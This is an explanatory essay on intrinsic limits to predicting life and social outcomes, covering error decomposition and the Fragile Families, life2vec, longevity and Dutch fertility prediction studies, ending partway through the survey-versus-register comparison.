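# Are There Intrinsic Limits to Predicting Social and Political Outcomes?

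## What does it mean to say that an outcome cannot be predicted?

Researchers in sociology, political science, economics and computer science study how accurately anyone can predict social and political outcomes, such as a teenager's school grades, the sales of a song, the spread of a post or the outbreak of a war, given rich data and strong methods. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* that studies of individual lives typically find low predictability, though it varies by outcome and dataset. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some of the error comes from unrecorded facts and from models that make poor use of the recorded ones, and this part should shrink with time. The rest may be chance, which no forecaster could predict.

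How much of the error comes from chance matters beyond social science, because foresight gives power. Someone who knew which bill would pass or which alliance would break could act early and with less effort. A superintelligence (a hypothetical AI far better than any human or human team at nearly all cognitive tasks) would gain a great deal from such knowledge if better thinking could produce it. But if most of the error comes from chance, a superintelligence would predict elections and careers only somewhat better than today's best forecasters.

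The word "unpredictable" is ambiguous because an outcome can fail to be predictable in two ways. *As good as it gets* repeats Wright and Goodwin's definition, which counts an outcome as predictable when forecasters can produce well-calibrated probabilities for it (events they put at 30% happen about 30% of the time) and the true spread of possible results is not too wide. Forecasts of a fair coin toss can be perfectly calibrated, but the spread is too wide for the toss to count as predictable. Arguments about limits are mostly about spread, meaning how close to 0% or 100% a well-calibrated probability can get.

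### Prediction tasks and their scores

Predictability can be tested only for a specific prediction task. For example, researchers can test whether a given questionnaire, filled in on the wedding day, allows a good forecast of divorce within ten years, but not whether divorce is predictable in general. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) therefore begins with the prediction task, which consists of the information allowed (the "features"), an outcome that occurs later, and the process that supplies cases to learn from. The time between the information and the outcome is the horizon. In the task they studied, the features were survey answers from a child's birth to age 9, the outcome was average grades at 15, and the training cases were 2,121 children. Changing any of these makes a new task, which may be much easier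 or harder.

A model has to be scored on cases that were not used to build it, since a flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data. Organisers therefore keep back holdout data. With 1,000 families, for example, they might give modellers the outcomes for 700 and score the predictions only on the other 300. The same precaution applies to choosing among models. Cantrell and colleagues trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome they studied. They picked the best model on one part of the data and scored it on another, because the best of thousands of models will look more accurate than it is if it is scored on the data used to choose it.

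Most of the studies of life outcomes report R-squared on holdout data:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from always guessing the training average)

If guessing the average grade gives a mean squared error of 0.40 and a model gives 0.30, R-squared is 0.25 because the model's error is 25% lower. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than guessing the average. Negative values, which do occur on new data, mean the model does worse. For a yes/no outcome, researchers use the predicted probability as the prediction and code the outcome as 1 or 0.

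Forecasting tournaments usually use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it does not, while one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. (Some authors sum over both possible answers, which doubles every figure.) Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, list the Brier score among the strictly proper losses, measures for which only the true probability gives the best expected score. Forecasters therefore have a reason to report the probability they believe. For yes/no outcomes, R-squared is the Brier score on a different scale. It equals 1 minus the model's Brier score divided by the score from always stating the average rate.

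The F1 score, by contrast, evaluates yes/no predictions, not the probabilities behind them. It combines recall, the share of real cases that the model found, with precision, the share of flagged cases that were real, as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). In *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), the best model using Dutch government records found 64% of the people who had a child within three years, and 55% of the people it flagged had one, which gives an F1 of 0.59. The score depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Flagging everyone gives an F1 of 0.26 when 15% of people have the outcome and 0.67 when half do, so F1 scores from populations with different rates can't be compared directly.

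Simple rules can also make accurate predictions. Weather forecasters have long compared their models with rules such as "tomorrow will be like today", and they call the improvement skill. Cantrell and colleagues apply this idea to life outcomes by subtracting the R-squared of a one-variable regression from that of the full model. If a large model of school grades has an R-squared of 0.20 and a regression on the mother's education alone has one of 0.15, the skill is 0.05.

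### Two sources of error

Take all the people who share the same value on every recorded feature. Lundberg and colleagues call them observationally identical. Any model must give them all the same prediction, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the group's true average. A forecast for one person can therefore go wrong in two ways: the person may lie far from the group average, or the model may have the group average wrong. In symbols, with Y for the outcome, X for the features and f(X) for the model's prediction:

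E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The left side is the expected squared error. The first term on the right is the variance in outcomes among people with the same observed characteristics, which Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible error. The second term is learning error, the squared gap between the prediction and the true average for that group. The two terms add up to the expected squared error because individual departures from the group average cancel out, whatever the model predicted.

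Suppose 100 families look identical in the data, and landlords evict 15 of them within a year. The best forecast is 15% for every family, which has a Brier score of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. No algorithm using only these data can do better on average. An algorithm that predicts 25% for every family adds a learning error of 0.10² = 0.01, which raises the Brier score to 0.1375 and gives an R-squared of about −0.08.

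Suppose someone then learns whether each household fell behind on rent last winter. This splits the families into 30 with an eviction rate of 40% (12 evictions) and 70 with a rate of about 4% (3 evictions). If each family's forecast is its group's rate, the squared errors sum to 7.2 for the 30 families and about 2.9 for the 70. The Brier score therefore drops to about 0.10, and R-squared rises from 0 to about 0.21. The new variable has removed about a fifth of the error previously counted as irreducible, with no improvement in method.

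The same forecast looks quite different when measured by F1. Flagging the 30 riskier families gives 80% recall, 40% precision and an F1 of 0.53. If the model flags only families whose risk exceeds one half, it flags nobody, even though its probabilities are the best that the information permits.

Irreducible error depends on the prediction task, and a different task may have much less of it. Lundberg and colleagues say explicitly that only changing the task can lower it. In interviews with families, they found many kinds of information that might have been missing, as well as events, such as a parent's death, that no survey could have recorded because they happened after the last one.

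This is also why "more data" is an ambiguous remedy. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), an earlier working paper by the same team, points out that more cases reduce learning error but not irreducible error. More features reduce irreducible error but can increase learning error, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially and each combination has fewer cases to learn from. With the 12,942 survey items in their task, even yes/no answers would allow more combinations than there have ever been people. The eviction example shows the same problem on a small scale. A modeller with only ten past families in arrears will typically misjudge the 40% rate by about 15 percentage points, and that mistake alone cancels roughly a quarter of the improvement from the new variable.

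### Chance, ignorance and three kinds of limit

Statisticians have long distinguished aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance that more knowledge could remove. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but a dictionary would remove their uncertainty about the word and not about the coin flip.

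Irreducible error contains whatever chance there is plus everything relevant that the features leave out. The unrecorded rent arrears were part of it because the task did not include them, even though the uncertainty they caused was epistemic. Equating aleatoric uncertainty with irreducible error, and epistemic uncertainty with learning error, is therefore a consequential mistake in social prediction.

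Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn that the two labels depend on the setting, because adding a feature can separate cases that had seemed randomly mixed. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) go further in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, arguing that machine-learning researchers use the two words for more than two quantities. "Aleatoric" has meant the scatter in the training data, the scatter in the test data, and the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited training, which can differ. According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and co-authors reply that the distinction is sound and that the failures belong to particular mathematical frameworks. Neither argument undermines the decomposition above, which stays clear as long as one states what information the forecaster had.

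In standard quantum mechanics, no extra information would let anyone predict when a given atom will decay. A die roll, by contrast, is random only to someone who does not track its motion in detail. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) observes that the word "aleatoric" covers both cases, although a richer model could remove only the uncertainty about the die.

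A claim that an outcome cannot be predicted may refer to any of three limits. The present limit is the best accuracy attainable with existing data and methods. The practical limit is the best accuracy attainable with any data that someone could gather before the outcome, at an affordable cost and with instruments that could be built. The limit in principle is the best accuracy attainable by a forecaster with complete knowledge of the present state of the world and unlimited power to calculate. Pierre-Simon Laplace described such an intellect in 1814 and concluded that nothing would be uncertain to it, but quantum mechanics has since given reason to doubt this.

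For the 100 families, the present limit on accuracy depends on the survey and the software. Adding bank records and the landlord's messages might raise accuracy well above that limit. Laplace's intellect would have predicted the car accident that makes a tenant lose her job next spring, but these records would not include it, so the practical limit may still be far below certainty.

People easily confuse these limits. A poor result in a prediction contest is direct evidence about the present limit, but only indirect evidence about the others. It is just as common to make the opposite mistake and assume that if the world might be predictable in principle, a forecaster who has to collect data could predict it. The practical limit matters most for a superintelligence, because such a system could greatly reduce learning error and might find new sources of data, but would still have to observe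 the world to know about it.

### Can anyone tell where the ceiling is?

Some scholars think that nobody can locate these limits from the record of past predictions. Yan and Rahal (2024) argue this in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, a short peer-reviewed correspondence whose final version appeared in *Nature Computational Science* in March 2025. They divide the gap between a current prediction and the true outcome into four parts. One part is aleatoric, and the other three are epistemic: errors in measuring or choosing the features, errors in measuring the outcome, and the model's failure to find the true relation between them.

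Researchers observe only the total. To conclude that the remainder is chance, they would have to know that the three epistemic parts were zero. They cannot check this, because they cannot list the relevant facts they have failed to measure. They also cannot foresee what will become measurable or how powerful algorithms will become. Yan and Rahal give the example of epigenetic data, which only recently became feasible to collect. Every statement about predictability is therefore conditional on a particular set of information, and Yan and Rahal advise making only tentative claims about what current data and technology allow.

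The eviction example supports them. Before the arrears variable was found, a hundred teams using different methods could have all reached a Brier score of 0.1275 and gained nothing from more cases. That would have looked like a ceiling on accuracy, and for that task it was one, but the teams could not have known from their scores that one extra question would lower the error by a fifth.

Still, the title overstates the argument, because the ceiling is sometimes knowable when the information is held fixed. If the features are fixed and few, and many cases share each combination, researchers can average the outcomes within each combination and measure the variance that remains. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, agree that the best achievable R-squared cannot be inferred directly from an existing model's R-squared, but they treat it as something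 to estimate by other means. For classification, *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) belongs to a long line of work on estimating the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any model could reach on a given distribution of data. Knowledge from outside the prediction contest can also help. Sivak and colleagues, for example, used the biology of conception to simulate a ceiling for predicting births.

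Holdout data can show how accurate a model is, but not how much better a forecaster with other information could do. Rahal therefore overstates the point when he says, in the announcement by the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science at Oxford, that a model's true accuracy stays unknown until its predictions are perfect.

In their supplement, Yan and Rahal treat aleatoric error as fixed once the outcome is defined, but in their main text they say, rightly, that it is easier to predict someone's vote at the next election than three elections ahead. These statements are consistent only if the definition includes the date of the forecast. Aleatoric error then grows with the forecast horizon, and there may be a low limit on how accurately anyone can predict an outcome far in advance, even if it is nearly certain the day before.

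Yan and Rahal write that life trajectories may become trivial to predict, but by their own argument, no one has more reason to expect this than to rule it out. Deliberately changing the information used for prediction can provide evidence either way. They recommend adding, removing or better measuring particular features within a single prediction exercise, and recording how fast each kind of error falls.

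## How well can researchers predict the course of individual lives?

The best-known test of how well lives can be predicted is the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that sociologists at Princeton University ran in 2017. It used a survey that has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned the parents when the child was born and again when the child was 1, 3, 5 and 9. By age 9 they were also questioning teachers and the children themselves. They tested the children's vocabulary and reading, measured their height and weight, and made notes on the home and neighbourhood. By 2020 researchers had published more than 750 articles using these data.

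The contest described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) used answers from age 15 that the survey team had collected but not yet released. The organisers gave contestants 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9, together with the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. Contestants had to predict the same outcomes for the other half. A public leaderboard showed them how they were doing on 530 of those families, and the organisers kept the remaining 1,591 as holdout data until the contest ended.

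The six outcomes were the child's average school grade and "grit" (perseverance), eviction, material hardship such as hunger or unpaid bills, whether the child's main caregiver had been laid off, and whether that caregiver had been through a job training programme. The organisers received valid submissions from 160 teams, many of which used machine-learning methods that are rare in sociology.

No team predicted any of the six outcomes well. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) gives the best R-squared as 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs, with the other three at 0.05 or 0.06. An R-squared of 0.19 means that the best model of grades had a squared error 19% lower than guessing the average for every child. Taking the square root (√0.81 = 0.90) shows that its typical error was only about 10% smaller. At an R-squared of 0.05, the improvement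 is less than 3%. Even these scores are slightly inflated, because the organisers used the same holdout families to pick the best of 160 submissions and to score it.

The winning submissions also did only slightly better than a standard regression that Salganik and colleagues ran on four variables chosen by an expert: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself (or a close stand-in) when the child was 9. That regression beat many of the other submissions.

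### Why the teams agreed with one another

The teams prepared the data differently and used different algorithms, but their predictions were much the same. For every outcome, the two most dissimilar submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth.

Predicted grades bunched near the average while real grades ran from 1 to 4, as one would expect when the data contain only a little useful information. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts values near the average unless the data clearly support a different prediction, and these data rarely did. All the teams made large errors on the same few children, mostly those with unusually high or low grades. For eviction, layoffs and job training, the large errors were for families who had experienced the event.

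The same pattern explains why the organisers gained so little when they combined submissions. Averaging helps when models make different mistakes, since the mistakes then partly cancel. For any one child, with Y for the true outcome, fᵢ for the prediction of model i and f̄ for the average prediction:

(f̄ − Y)² = average of (fᵢ − Y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The last term is the gain from averaging, and it depends only on how far the models disagree. Suppose two models predict grade averages of 3.0 and 3.1 for a girl whose actual average is 1.5. Their squared errors are 2.25 and 2.56, which average 2.405. The combined prediction of 3.05 has a squared error of 2.4025, so averaging reduces the error by about 0.1%.

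Agreement among 160 teams is good evidence that the choice of algorithm mattered little, but weaker evidence that they had reached the irreducible error (the part that no method can remove without new information). All the teams trained their models on the same 2,121 families, so an accidental pattern in that sample would have skewed their predictions in the same direction. The sample was also small for the task. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000 and the model included only interactions between pairs of them, it would have 500,500 coefficients to estimate.

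### Interviews with forty families

To find out why the predictions had failed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families, conducting 114 interviews in all. They over-represented children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's prediction, and included some whose grades it had predicted well. None of the children had been in the training data. The person leading each interview did not know the child's predicted or actual grades, which made it harder to steer the conversation towards a convenient explanation.

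One of the children, whom the researchers call Bella, had parents with stable jobs who married soon after her birth. The winning model predicted an average grade of 3.06, but she reported 1.50. After the age-9 interview, her father had died unexpectedly and her mother had become depressed. Bella was left more or less without parents, began to struggle at school, and eventually dropped out.

Charles attended an online school and mostly did well, working in the family dining room where his parents could see him. But during the one term the survey asked about, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. The model predicted a GPA of 3.15, and he reported 1.75. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

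The interviewers identified three sources of irreducible error, and both cases are examples of the first, events that happen after the last measurement. The second is facts that the survey could have recorded but did not. One girl, Lola, did much better than predicted (3.75 against 3.04), perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school and her grandparents later took her in. The third is crude measurement. Hennessey, who reported 1.25 against a predicted 2.71, had said in the survey at age 9 that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. Children whose mothers were merely distant would have chosen the same answer, but Hennessey and her mother fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

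These explanations all came after the fact. The death of Bella's father makes her grades understandable, but other children lose a father and keep their grades up, and 40 interviews cannot show how many. Choosing children whose outcomes were predicted very badly also makes dramatic stories more likely. It is probably more informative that the interviewers did not find a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. They found circumstances specific to each family. One boy's landlord had built a gym in the basement to support the boy's interest in fitness, and a wealthy family from another state had mentored another child. To capture such facts, a survey would need a huge number of questions, most of them irrelevant to most families.

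Part of the prediction error for Charles came from choosing a single school term as the outcome. An average over several years would have smoothed out his bad term, but it would have done little to reduce the error for Bella.

### Nearly five hundred outcomes

The organisers picked only six outcomes and could have happened to pick hard ones. Cantrell and colleagues tested this by trying to predict 484 outcomes from the age-15 wave of the same survey, including honours courses, breakfast habits, drug dealing, household income and whether the home was dark inside. They spent hundreds of hours preparing the data. For each outcome they tried up to 15,160 models, combining 17 model types with many settings and various ways of scaling and selecting the variables.

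The median R-squared was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The median skill over a one-variable regression was 0.01. Some outcomes were far more predictable, though often a single variable did most of the work:

| Outcome at age 15 | R-squared, selected model | R-squared, one variable |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
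| Height, from several measures | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Body mass index, measured at home | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income in the past year | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Caregiver ever smoked regularly | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Doctor ever diagnosed asthma | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Cantrell and colleagues found that a model of height using only the child's sex and height percentile at age 9 had an R-squared of 0.62, matching the best of their thousands of models. The full procedure had nearly doubled the R-squared of the original simple model, but that model used only the child's sex. Most outcomes in the table change slowly or cannot be undone. A parent who had smoked regularly by the time the child was 9 will still have done so when the child is 15, so the earlier data already contain part of the answer.

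Outcomes about parents alone were more predictable (median 0.11) than outcomes about the teenager alone (0.02), and this was not simply because the survey had asked parents the same questions before. Scales that combine several answers were more predictable than other outcomes (0.02), though their median of 0.06 was still very low. The researchers had expected scales to be more predictable because chance events that affect one answer tend to cancel out across many.

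For the five outcomes that both studies covered, the Challenge winners' scores fell within the margin of error of the new results. The 2017 teams therefore probably did not miss anything that more effort with standard methods would have found. The new study provides little evidence about the effect of sample size, however, because so far it has used only the 2,121 families that the Challenge teams trained on. The researchers are holding back the other half of the data for a final check. They also did not test newer methods, such as models pretrained on many other tables of data, and they say it is an open question how well these would perform.

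### Length of life and luck

Much larger samples exist for some outcomes. Breen and Seltzer's 2026 paper, *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, studied 121,000 American men born in 1910. It used each man's social and economic characteristics from the 1940 census, when he was 29 or 30, to predict his age at death. The death records covered ages 65 to 95. The best model combined seven algorithms and explained 1.3% of the variation in age at death in the holdout data. Nearly all its predictions fell between 76 and 82. Results were similar for every birth year from 1900 to 1920, and for a separate sample that included women.

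Yet the same data show large differences between groups. Among men who reached 65, those with a college education lived nearly three years longer than those with only elementary schooling. The two findings are compatible because R-squared depends on the spread within groups as well as the gap between them. If a share p of people belongs to a group whose average is higher by d, membership contributes p(1 − p)d² to the total variance. Suppose one man in ten belongs to a group that lives three years longer on average, and lifespans within each group have a standard deviation of seven years. Membership then contributes 0.1 × 0.9 × 9 = 0.81 to a total variance of about 49.8, or 1.6%. Knowing a man's group would therefore be almost useless for predicting when he will die, even though a three-year gap matters a great deal to public health.

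Breen and Seltzer conclude that mortality is a highly random process. Their data support only the narrower claim that a man's education, income and similar facts at 30 are poor predictors of how long he will live past 65. The census did not record his blood pressure or what he smoked over the next forty years. They also cite a 1988 result by the demographer James Vaupel that even if people inherited their whole underlying risk of death from their parents, it would explain only 2 to 5% of the variance in lifespan. But models of that kind treat the moment of death as random once the risk is given, so they are not evidence that it is random.

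Some sociologists now treat luck as a subject in its own right. In *Luck and Predictability in the Life Course*, a review for the *Annual Review of Sociology*, Sage, van de Rijt and colleagues (2026) bring together theories about luck in achievement, prediction studies such as the Challenge, and studies that estimate how random events change people's lives. They consider unexpected events a likely cause of the poor predictions. The studies of random events are especially useful here because they measure the effect of chance directly. *Unequal Luck*, a paper on educational inequality, uses the more common method of treating a regression's unexplained variance as an indirect sign of luck. That variance would also include influences that a better questionnaire could have recorded, such as Lola's neighbour.

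Researchers could in principle add up the estimated effects of single events to see how much of the prediction error they explain. Suppose 5% of children lose a parent between 9 and 15, and that this lowers their grades by half a point on average. By the formula above, these deaths add 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.25, or about 0.012, to the variance in grades. If the total variance is 0.40, that is 3%. It would take about 27 unrelated kinds of event, each as common and as harmful, to account for the 81% that the best Challenge model left unexplained. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that major shocks like the one in Bella's life are unlikely to explain all of the error. The rest would have to come from many small accidents, from facts that nobody recorded, and from learning error (the model's failure to make the best use of its data).

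In *Why life outcomes are hard to predict*, Liou, Bailey and colleagues (2023) argue that the difficulty is inherent, partly because people and their surroundings keep changing and partly because the two interact in complicated ways. Both are real obstacles, but both could exist even if nothing happened by chance. A planet's orbit also changes constantly under many influences, and astronomers can predict it because they can measure those influences and know the law that determines their effects.

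### Do the low scores reveal an intrinsic limit?

Some writers see the results of the Fragile Families Challenge as evidence of an intrinsic limit. The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) attributes the results partly to random shocks in the long gap between the data and the outcomes, and says these shocks substantially lower the theoretical ceiling on prediction. Salganik and colleagues more cautiously described practical limits in some settings, and stressed that they had tested six outcomes with one survey and one group of families.

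The philosophers of science Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that the Challenge's results support expecting poor predictions from the data researchers usually have, particularly for young and disadvantaged people, but do not show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. To show that, the models would have to be varied enough, and the sample large enough, for the best model to come close to the best possible use of the data. The low scores would also have to persist after researchers had ruled out missing variables and badly defined outcomes. Freiesleben and Zezulka judge that the Challenge went a long way towards providing varied models, but that its sample was small for so many variables and that the interviews found gaps in the data.

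That seems right, and later work allows a more definite verdict on several of the specific objections.

Cantrell and colleagues have largely rebutted the suggestion that the six outcomes were unusually hard to predict or that the teams used standard methods badly.

Teenagers sometimes misremember the grades they report, and no model can predict random errors in their answers. These errors limit the R-squared a model can reach. If 80% of the variance in reported grades reflects real grades and the rest is noise, a perfect forecaster of real grades would score 0.80. A model that scores 0.19 on reported grades would then score about 0.19 ÷ 0.80 = 0.24 on real grades, so noise of this size explains only a small part of the shortfall from perfect prediction.

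The survey recorded some physical traits in two ways, so the results for the 484 outcomes give a rough check on the effect of self-reporting. The R-squared for height was 0.62 when height came from several measures and 0.61 when the teenagers reported it themselves. For body mass index, it fell from 0.59 with home measurements to 0.42 with self-reports. Self-reporting can therefore lower the R-squared substantially, though the comparison is loose because interviewers visited only some of the homes. Self-reporting may well distort answers about grit or hardship more than answers about height.

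The organisers withheld genetic and geographic data to protect the families' privacy. Genetic data could plausibly improve predictions of grades, since twin studies attribute roughly half of the differences in educational achievement to genes. But a forecaster needs to know which variants matter. Current polygenic scores, which add up the estimated effects of many variants, account for about 12 to 16% of the variance in adults' years of schooling. Adding such a score would raise the R-squared by less than that, because some of the information would overlap with what the survey already recorded about parents and early test results.

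Other kinds of information may improve predictions more. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, used language models to analyse short essays that children had written at age 11 about their hopes for the future. The essays predicted cognitive ability and final educational attainment about as well as teachers' assessments, and better than genetic data. Together, all three predicted cognitive ability almost as well as one sitting of a standard test predicts the next. Some of the error that looks irreducible in survey-based predictions is therefore due to missing information. But cognitive ability is a stable trait, so success in predicting it is weak evidence that evictions or layoffs can be predicted. It is still unknown how much the families' locations would improve predictions, because the rerun with 484 outcomes did not test this.

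The Fragile Families Challenge scores should not be generalized to everyone, because the survey over-represents poor urban families and 15 is a turbulent age. Older or richer people may lead more predictable lives. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study by Zheng and Cheng in which the R-squared for the hourly wages of people in their forties reached 0.53, although total income and employment remained hard to predict. Breen and Seltzer explained less of the variation in lifespan among Black Americans and among men with little income or schooling.

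The objection about the six-year horizon is still open. Cantrell and colleagues note that American social services often predict only weeks or months ahead, and that nobody has established how quickly accuracy falls with time. A forecast of Bella's grades made when she was 14 could have taken her father's recorded death into account. A forecast made when she was 9 could have done so only if there was already some sign that he would die, perhaps in his medical records. Events like this are the best candidates for a lasting limit on long-range predictions about individuals, but they do not show that the same limit applies to predictions a month ahead.

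Predictions of individual lives may be poor because samples are too small. The longevity study, which included 121,000 men, answers this objection for predictions based on a few census facts. The objection still stands for predictions based on thousands of detailed variables, because long-running surveys are too expensive to follow more than a few thousand people. Government records cover whole populations but contain different and often less relevant information. Sivak and colleagues found that births were difficult to predict even with records of the entire Dutch population.

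## Do population registers and language models predict lives better?

Teams in the Fragile Families Challenge had only 2,121 families to learn from, so researchers had good reason to hope that larger datasets would improve predictions. Denmark and the Netherlands keep register data, which are government administrative records covering the whole population. They contain years of data on millions of people, often including the exact date of a move, a new job or a hospital visit.

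Transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models, seemed well suited to population registers because they learn from long sequences and can use the order and timing of events. Social scientists usually summarise each life as one row in a table, which loses much of that information. More cases should reduce learning error, and more detailed histories might reduce irreducible error as well.

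### Turning lives into sentences

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, applied this idea to Danish records from 2008 to 2015. Their model, life2vec, represents a life as a kind of text. Each income record or hospital contact becomes a short sentence of tokens, the units that a language model processes. A token might stand for a type of job, a town, one of 100 income levels or one of 704 groups of diagnoses. Each of these sentences also includes the person's age and the number of days since 1 January 2008. An opening sentence gives the person's sex, birth month, birth year and origin, and the others follow in date order.

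In the first stage of training, the researchers hid or changed some tokens, and the model learned to recover the originals from the rest of the life. They also swapped some events and trained the model to detect the swaps. This stage required data on many lives but no particular outcome to predict. By the end of this stage, the model had arranged the 100 income levels in the right order, although they had started as arbitrary labels. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model further on one outcome at a time, such as death within four years.

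In the journal version, Savcisens and colleagues (2024) predicted which Danes aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years after 1 January 2016. They scored the predictions with a Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well yes/no predictions match what happened, corrected for people who emigrated or disappeared. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Their model, life2vec, scored 0.41, 11% better than the comparison models, and its score rose as they added more kinds of data.

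Savcisens and colleagues contrast this result with the Challenge's, writing that with highly detailed data "a different picture of individual-level predictability emerges". But they predicted different outcomes in a different country, over four years instead of six, and used a different score, so their work neither confirms nor refutes the practical limits that Salganik and colleagues described. They also tried to predict how people answered ten questions about extraversion, but the model's agreement with the real answers stayed below 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

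### Why 78% accuracy gives little foresight

Scientific American reported that life2vec was about 78% accurate for deaths and about 73% accurate for moves abroad, and warned that it was hard to know what accuracy meant here. The figure for deaths comes from a test in which deaths and survivals were equally common. In the actual population, more than 95% of people in this age group survived the four years, so predicting survival for everyone would have been more accurate than 78%. Balancing the test is a sensible way to compare models because predicting survival for everyone then scores only 50%, but the resulting accuracy is a misleading measure of how well the model could predict deaths in the real population.

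Suppose 300 out of 10,000 people die within four years, and a model correctly classifies 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive. It flags 234 of the people who die but also 2,134 of the 9,700 survivors, so only about one in ten flagged people dies. A stricter threshold would flag fewer survivors but miss more of the deaths.

Such a model could still help a health service decide whom to screen, since in this example about 10% of the flagged people die, compared with less than 1% of the others. But any one flagged person will probably survive. In Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*, the health researcher Christina Silcox said she would not put much trust in the individual predictions, and saw this as a limitation of the whole field.

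Savcisens and colleagues also looked at five people who had died even though the model put them at or near the lowest risk. Two died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack. Some of these deaths may have been predictable from other data. A tumour may already have been growing at the end of 2015, and a scan might have found it. An accident three years later is much more likely to have been unpredictable from any record.

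### A contest to predict births

The PreFer contest (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands) allowed a more direct test because it compared different kinds of model on the same task. The organisers described the design in *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) and ran the contest that year. Sivak and colleagues published the full results in 2026.

Contestants used data up to the end of 2020 to predict who, among Dutch residents aged 18 to 45, would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. Births suit such a test because birth records contain few errors, unlike teenagers' reports of their own grades. The survey data came from the LISS panel, which has questioned Dutch households since 2007 on subjects such as work, health, relationships and plans for children. The registers covered about 6 million people and included family ties, neighbours, colleagues, income,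 housing and education. The organisers left out prescriptions, treatments and healthcare costs because that information was too sensitive.

In all, 147 researchers in 41 teams made valid submissions for the survey. Twelve teams then worked with the registers.

| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Training cases with known outcomes | 987 | about 4 million |
| Holdout cases | 395 | more than 1 million |
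| Share who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| Valid submissions | 69 | 11 |
| F1, simple demographic model | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| F1, best submission | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| R-squared, best submission | 0.53 | 0.35 |

These R-squared values are far above the median of 0.03 that Cantrell and colleagues found for 484 outcomes in the Fragile Families data, so births over three years are among the more predictable life outcomes. The best survey model was right about 91% of the people it predicted would have a child, but it still missed a third of those who had one.

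The best F1 scores were three times those of the demographic model, which used age, sex, education, partnership and existing children. This ratio exaggerates the improvement, because the demographic model flagged only people whose predicted probability was above one half, while the winning team chose its threshold for the register data to maximise F1. R-squared does not depend on a threshold, and on the register data it rose from 0.15 for the demographic model to 0.35 for the winning model. The winning model therefore removed about a quarter of the squared error the demographic model had left.

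The same team won both parts with boosted decision trees, a well-established method that adds together many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. For the registers, the team used about 100 hand-picked variables. Another team built a transformer on the same principle as life2vec and trained it from scratch on about 19 million Dutch life sequences. It scored 0.57, as did a language model that used written summaries of people's lives. With more than a million holdout cases, the gap between 0.57 and 0.59 is unlikely to be sampling error, but it is small.

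The models also made many of the same mistakes. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child, and combining submissions did not raise the score.

Some of the success came from detecting existing pregnancies. Babies born up to about September 2021 had already been conceived when the data ended, and those nine months are a quarter of the three-year window. The survey recorded current pregnancies, while the register teams had no medical records and could see only indirect signs. The best register model detected a smaller share of births as the months passed, with the steepest drop at the start.

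### Comparing the survey with the registers

A survey model trained on fewer than a thousand people seems to have beaten a register model trained on 4 million, but the raw scores exaggerate its lead. Its F1 was higher partly because dropout left the survey sample with a higher share of births. The organisers could count a birth if a panel member reported a baby in 2021 and then left, but they had to exclude members who left without reporting one, because they could not know whether a baby came later.

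Sivak and colleagues corrected for this by looking up missing outcomes in the registers. When they retrained the best survey model on the more complete sample, its F1 on the original holdout cases fell from 0.76 to 0.68. When they also removed some parents from the holdout data to match the 15% rate in the registers, it fell to 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.69). That interval includes the register model's 0.59, so the survey model may not really be better on this measure.

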